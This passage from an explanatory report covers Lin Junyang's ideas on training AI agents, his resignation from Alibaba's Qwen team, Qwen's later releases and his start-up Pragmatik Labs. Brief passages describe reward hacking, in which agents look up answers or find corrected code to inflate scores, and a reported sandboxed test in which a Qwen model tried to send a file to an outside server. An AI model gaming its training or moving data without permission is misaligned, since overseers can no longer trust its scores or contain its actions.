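Lin spent most of the essay on what should come next, arguing that models should now learn to think in order to act and that this changes how a company has to train them. He had already told developers in 2025, while speaking for Qwen, that AI was moving from training models to training agents, and the essay developed that view. Zhidongxi's *林俊旸官宣AI创企语用科技！腾讯投了，做Agent* (2026) reports that his new company also works on agents, both digital and physical.

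Reasoning models improved quickly in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. The model attempts a problem, a program marks the result, and training adjusts the model's parameters. An agent needs more complex surroundings. It may use a browser, a search engine and a terminal for running code, and each action changes what it faces next. Lin called these surroundings the environment and considered them part of the training system.

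They also slow training down. When a coding agent writes a program, it has to wait for the tests to run. During that wait, the chips that generate the agent's attempts sit idle, and the chips that update the model run short of finished attempts to train on. Lin proposed separating generation from model updates more cleanly. He warned that experiments would otherwise become painfully slow long before the agent was good enough. Buying more chips would not solve this by itself, because many of the new ones would also sit idle.

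Lin also wanted the environments to be stable, realistic, varied and hard to cheat. He expected companies to compete less on their learning algorithms and more on their environments and on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and coordinates several agents. One agent might plan the work and pass it to specialist agents, which would hand narrower jobs to others.

### What Lin said about safety

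Lin spoke most directly about safety at the January panel. He expected future models to respond to their surroundings without a person prompting them. In Geopolitechs' translation, he says this made him worry less about a model saying the wrong thing than about one doing the wrong thing. His deliberately extreme example was an AI throwing a bomb into a conference hall. He compared training such a system to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. Du (2026), in *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits*, reports that he called for much stronger "AI safety education". Given his comparison to raising a child, he probably meant teaching the AI rather than the public.

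In the essay, Lin also warned about reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. He considered this the hardest challenge in training agents. A model with a search tool might look up the answers during training, and a coding agent might find the later, corrected version of a program among the files it can access. The model's scores would then look superhuman, although it had mostly learned to cheat. Better tools can make a model more useful, but they also give it more ways to cheat. Lin called for stronger tests, protection against cheating and better-designed environments, but did not describe specific methods.

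Lin did not discuss the misuse of open-weight models in the 2025 talk or the essay, and neither translation of the panel contains anything on it. Yet openness makes the concerns he did raise harder to deal with. A company can change or withdraw a closed model that it finds behaves dangerously, but it can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded, and they can retrain it to behave differently. In 2025 Lin presented this freedom purely as a benefit, telling developers that they could change most Qwen models and use them in their businesses without asking the team for permission.

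### How Lin's aims compared with Wu's

Lin and Wu both named AGI as a goal, but Lin described it more modestly. Wu talked about replacing most routine human work and then about superintelligence. Lin told the panel that the great appeal of AI was its ability to solve rare problems. He imagined a person who had searched everywhere for help and found none until an AI provided it. Lin did not reject superintelligence, though, and his own company later advertised for people who wanted to build it.

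Lin also spoke differently from Wu about pace, saying that technical progress was linear and only felt exponential. He said even ChatGPT had seemed like steady growth to people who built large models, and a small improvement in coding could save users so much work that it felt like a leap. He thought memory that made an AI seem like someone who really knew you was at least a year away. Steady progress could still justify Wu's spending if each step needs much more compute than the last, but it gives less reason to expect a sudden breakthrough.

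Lin was less awed than Wu by the prospect of AI improving AI. Eight months before Wu reported the Qwen3.8-Max experiment, Lin predicted that "AI training AI" would soon be a reality. But while Wu placed self-improvement in the final stage of AI, Lin thought that training models might become a standard procedure that a machine could follow. He thought it was harder for an AI to understand what its user wanted, because a shopping site can count clicks and purchases, but nobody has a comparable measure for an assistant involved in every part of a person's life.

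Wu's main approach was to build more data centres. Lin also wanted more compute, but he complained about how little was left for research after the team had met its delivery commitments. New servers would help only if Alibaba set some aside for research.

He also regretted missing a chance to design models and chips together. Alibaba's chip team needed three years to produce a chip, so in 2021 it asked him whether large models would still use the Transformer, the standard design for language models, three years later, and whether they would still handle images as well as text. Lin replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. The answer to both questions turned out to be yes, and he told the panel he wished he had pushed the chip team harder.

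## Why did Lin leave, and what did Alibaba change afterwards?

Lin gave no reason when he resigned. The best-supported explanation is that Tongyi Lab planned to split up the team he had built, leaving him in charge of less of it. Wu then took charge of Alibaba's model development himself, and in September 2026 the company presented Liu Dayiheng, one of Lin's former colleagues, as the new head of Qwen. The team still releases open models, but its newest flagship is closed. Lin founded a company in Shanghai to build agents, and investors reportedly valued it at $5 billion in November.

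### The resignation

The team was having public success when Lin left. On 2 March 2026 it released four small Qwen3.5 models for devices such as phones, and Elon Musk praised their "intelligence density" on X. Lin had been advertising jobs on the team's coding agent the week before. He submitted his resignation on the afternoon of 3 March, according to the LatePost report translated by Geopolitechs. At 00:11 Beijing time on 4 March he posted on X: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen."

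Several colleagues left too. Yu Bowen, who ran post-training, resigned the same day. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* also lists Kaixin Li, who had worked on Qwen3.5 and the vision models, among the departures. Hui Binyuan, the head of Qwen Code, had left for Meta in January. One investor told 36Kr that losing the whole group could delay Qwen by six months to a year.

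Tongyi Lab called an emergency all-hands meeting for around midday on 4 March. Wu, Zhou Jingren and Alibaba's head of personnel, Jiang Fang, took questions from staff, including Liu Dayiheng, who led the team's reinforcement learning work at the time. When someone raised the possibility of Lin's return, Jiang said the company would not put anyone on a pedestal or make exceptions at any cost, according to Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026).

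In a letter to staff the next day, Wu accepted the resignation and set up a task force for foundation models, the large general models on which Alibaba's other AI products depend. Pan and Chen reported for Reuters that Wu himself, Zhou Jingren and Wu Zeming, the group's chief technology officer, would coordinate it. Zhou also continued to lead Tongyi Lab. Eddie Wu promised to continue the open-source policy and spend more on AI research, China Daily reported. Caixin gives 7 March as Lin's last day.

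### One team or several

Under Lin, Qwen had its own people for pre-training and post-training. From mid-2025 it also built up its own infrastructure team to run the systems that train its models. Until then, Alibaba Cloud's general AI platform had done most of that work. Lin also wanted to bring together the people working on language, images, video and code to make training more efficient. His team once proposed merging with Wan, the Tongyi Lab team that makes image and video generators. The merger didn't happen, and Qwen built its own image generator.

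Tongyi Lab planned the reverse, dividing Qwen into units such as pre-training, post-training, visual understanding and image generation, and merging these with the matching teams elsewhere in the lab. Everyone would stay under Zhou Jingren, but Lin would manage fewer of them.

字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026) reports that Lin expected a split to slow the team down and make communication harder. Suppose a coding agent keeps misusing one of its tools. The cause might be bad examples in post-training, a gap in the pre-training data or a fault in the software that runs the agent's practice attempts. A leader in charge of all three can have people check each one and fix the fault. If they belong to separate departments, every fix requires a request to a manager with other priorities.

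Zhou's lab did need to reduce duplicated work, though. Qwen overlapped with Wan on image generators, with a team called Bailing on speech models, and with a third group on models for robots. Compute was so short that having two teams train similar models was wasteful. But a merger would have addressed this whether Wan joined Qwen, as Lin's team had proposed, or Qwen's image specialists joined Wan. The duplication was a good reason to combine teams, but a much weaker reason to separate pre-training from post-training.

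Rival companies organised model development in different ways. ByteDance divides work on its main models by training stage, and Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) says Meta also separates pre-training from post-training. Tencent, by contrast, had recently put Yao Shunyu in charge of both model training and infrastructure.

Zhou Hao's arrival made the dispute more personal. He had worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, joined Alibaba in January 2026 and soon moved to Tongyi Lab, where he reported to Zhou Jingren. Many employees expected him to run post-training, which would have ended Lin's control of one of the two main training stages. Recode China AI says that Zhou Jingren had recruited Zhou Hao personally and that Lin did not accept the arrangement easily. There were also rumours that Zhou Hao would take Lin's job, but 36Kr reported on 4 March that Zhou Hao's role was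 still under discussion.

### Complaints on both sides

LatePost reports that some executives were unhappy with the team's work and called Qwen3.5, unveiled on Lunar New Year's Eve, a "half-finished product". Recode China AI considered the Plus version ambitious but not the best open model available, since Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu were challenging Qwen in the rankings. Others doubted that open models brought in enough money.

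The Qwen app was another disappointment. Alibaba spent RMB 3 billion promoting it over the New Year holiday without significantly narrowing the gap with ByteDance's Doubao, which was approaching 200 million daily users. Lin's researchers don't deserve most of the blame, because an app's popularity also depends on its design, marketing and how early it started. But executives now expected the models to help the app and the cloud business win customers. A company source told Caixin that Alibaba Cloud preferred people who focused on applications to those who worked only on the models' capabilities.

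At the meeting, staff asked why start-ups could easily buy compute from Alibaba Cloud while the Qwen team was short of both compute and permission to hire. Zhou Jingren agreed that resources were tight, blamed "historical reasons" for the difference and said broader planning was under way. A simpler explanation is that start-ups pay for servers straight away, while research may earn nothing for years, so a cloud business under pressure to grow has good reason to serve start-ups first. Wu apologised for communicating poorly about the limits on compute and insisted that Qwen had always been his first priority.

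Management mainly answered that the reorganisation was an expansion and had nothing to do with internal politics. Jiang said it would bring in more people and resources, and admitted that the company had explained it badly. Management's account may well have been true, but it didn't answer Lin's objection, because a team can grow while its leader loses control of how the parts work together.

### How strong the evidence is

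Very little of this is on the record. Lin did not explain his departure in his post, and Alibaba confirmed it in the letter without giving a reason. The accounts of the meeting come from unnamed people, but many employees attended and the published versions broadly agree, so they are probably right about what the executives said.

The planned reorganisation is about as certain as anonymous sourcing allows, because LatePost, 36Kr and Caixin all reported it and executives defended it at the meeting. The timing and Lin's long-held views are good grounds for inferring that it drove him out, but LatePost said only that his decision "likely has something to do with" the restructuring. The claims about Lin's reaction to Zhou Hao and the executives' opinion of Qwen3.5 are weaker because they rest on fewer unnamed sources.

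A colleague said Lin had not chosen to leave, and there were rumours that Alibaba had forced him out. Cheng reports that 36Kr confirmed that Lin had submitted his own resignation, and that senior managers were still talking to him on 4 March. LatePost also says the news surprised the company, which makes a dismissal unlikely. The colleague may have meant that the reorganisation left Lin with a job he could not accept. On present evidence he resigned, probably under pressure from a change he opposed.

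### Wu takes charge of the models

Wu reorganised the AI business three times in the next few months, according to 超聚焦's *高管花式退场，阿里AI不需要“一号位”* (2026). In March he created a business group, Alibaba Token Hub (ATH), which he ran himself. It combined Tongyi Lab, the businesses that sold access to models and ran the Qwen app, and two other AI units. In April he set up a technology committee with himself as chair and made Zhou Jingren chief AI architect. In June he merged the unit that built the Tongyi models, including Qwen, with another Alibaba lab to form Token Foundry, which also reports directly to him.

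Zhou Jingren, whose lab had planned to break up Lin's team, lost the most from the June change. He had been looking after Qwen since Lin left three months earlier. He became Alibaba's chief scientist and got a new institute for long-term research, but lost control of the main model team. Within a week there were reports that he had submitted his resignation. Alibaba had not directly responded by 14 June, when 超聚焦 published an account describing the new title as a promotion that took away his power.

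Qwen had no settled leader until September. Osawa reported Liu Dayiheng's appointment in *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*, citing two employees, and Liu spoke as head of Qwen at the Apsara Conference on 22 September. Liu joined Alibaba in 2021 and had long been responsible for Qwen's pre-training. 字母榜 reports that after Lin left, Liu also took on post-training and coding, which would have kept together some of the work that Tongyi Lab had planned to separate. Liu is much less of a public figure than Lin was.

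Liu's plans had much in common with Lin's. Liu wanted agents that could do real work, models that handled text, images and sound together, and continued open releases. Like Wu, Liu saw larger models as one of the main routes to superintelligence, but was more cautious than Wu about self-improvement, saying that it had only begun to enter the training process.

Zhou Hao also stayed, as far as outsiders can tell. On 27 November the Qwen team denied an online article's claim that he had left and said it would sue the publisher, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). The article used the wrong Chinese character in his name, which makes it much weaker evidence than Alibaba's public denial.

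### Open and closed models since March

Alibaba kept its promise to continue releasing open models, but mostly for the smaller ones. These are some of the main language models it has released since Lin left:

| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max | By June 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open, but large hosting companies need a separate licence |
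| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Open |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Open |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | Open |

With Qwen4, Alibaba went back to selling its best model and giving away smaller ones. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported at the launch that small and medium-sized versions would follow as open models. The first appeared within three weeks.

That model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, has two features that Lin had wanted. It can accept more than a million tokens at once, and developers can choose among four levels of reasoning effort or turn reasoning off, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). These reasoning settings are closer to the smoothly adjustable model he had described than the separate Instruct and Thinking versions of 2025 were, although the developer still chooses the setting.

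### Where Qwen stands now

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and released it fully on 16 November. Some reports still describe Qwen4 as in training, which was true in September, when IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026) covered the Apsara Conference.

Qwen4-Max is among the leading models on some coding tests and well behind on others. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. According to Stan, it scored 75.7 on DeepSWE v1.1, just above Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. But it scored only 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1, another Chinese model.

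Qwen4 came sixth in CodeArena, a blind comparison of how well models build web pages and other front-end software (杨, 2026, *阿里Qwen4正式发布 单任务平均费用大降6成*). Qwen3.8-Max had reached first place there after its release in August, so Qwen can evidently improve and still lose ground if its rivals improve faster. In September, Qwen3.8-Max was also first for agents on Artificial Analysis's index, but only seventh for general intelligence.

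The cost savings were clearer. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell 62%, from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. Such savings matter a lot for agents because they use many tokens.

Alibaba also paid more attention to safety at this launch. It removed training data that would have made the model better at cyberattacks, kept data for finding and fixing software flaws, and added training to discourage the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Stan reports that in October the Canadian AI company Cohere had said Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Whatever the cause, this was the kind of wrong action Lin had worried about in January.

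### Pragmatik Labs

Lin registered the main Chinese company behind Pragmatik Labs on 13 May 2026, about two months after leaving Alibaba, and announced the venture in August. The lab continues the work on agents he started at Qwen. *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (Dina, 2026) lists four lines of work from the lab's website: digital agents for office and other knowledge work, physical agents, long-term research, and products that improve through use. The lab had no model or product to show at launch.

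The name comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how meaning depends on context. Lin was first drawn to linguistics when a friend recommended pragmatics to him. In his announcement, quoted in Chinese in *上海抢走林俊旸* (周, 2026), he added that the name also stood for pragmatism, which he said AGI should aim for. He seems to have meant that people should judge an AI by how useful it is in the world, which fits what he said at Qwen about solving people's rare problems.

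Two venture capital firms, Gaorong Ventures and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), led the first round. They invested $100 million each and Tencent $20 million, according to a report by The Information cited in 每日经济新闻's *前阿里千问技术负责人林俊旸创办AI公司，估值20亿美元，腾讯跟投* (2026). The round valued the company at about $2 billion. The Shanghai Future Industries Fund also invested. All of its RMB 10 billion comes from the city government, and it has at least 15 years to invest the money. Lin still controlled 88% of the Chinese company in August, so he had far more say over its structure than he had at Alibaba.

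The latest valuation is $5 billion, according to TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026), which takes the figure from Bloomberg. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the deal on 20 November. The new investors include the carmaker Geely, a potential user of physical agents. Neither Pragmatik Labs nor the new investors had responded to requests for comment, according to 凤凰网.

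Bloomberg is a reliable source for the valuation, but the valuation is weaker evidence of the company's worth than it seems. The round raised only tens of millions of dollars, so the new investors bought less than 2% of the company. They were paying mainly for Lin's record at Qwen and what he might build next.
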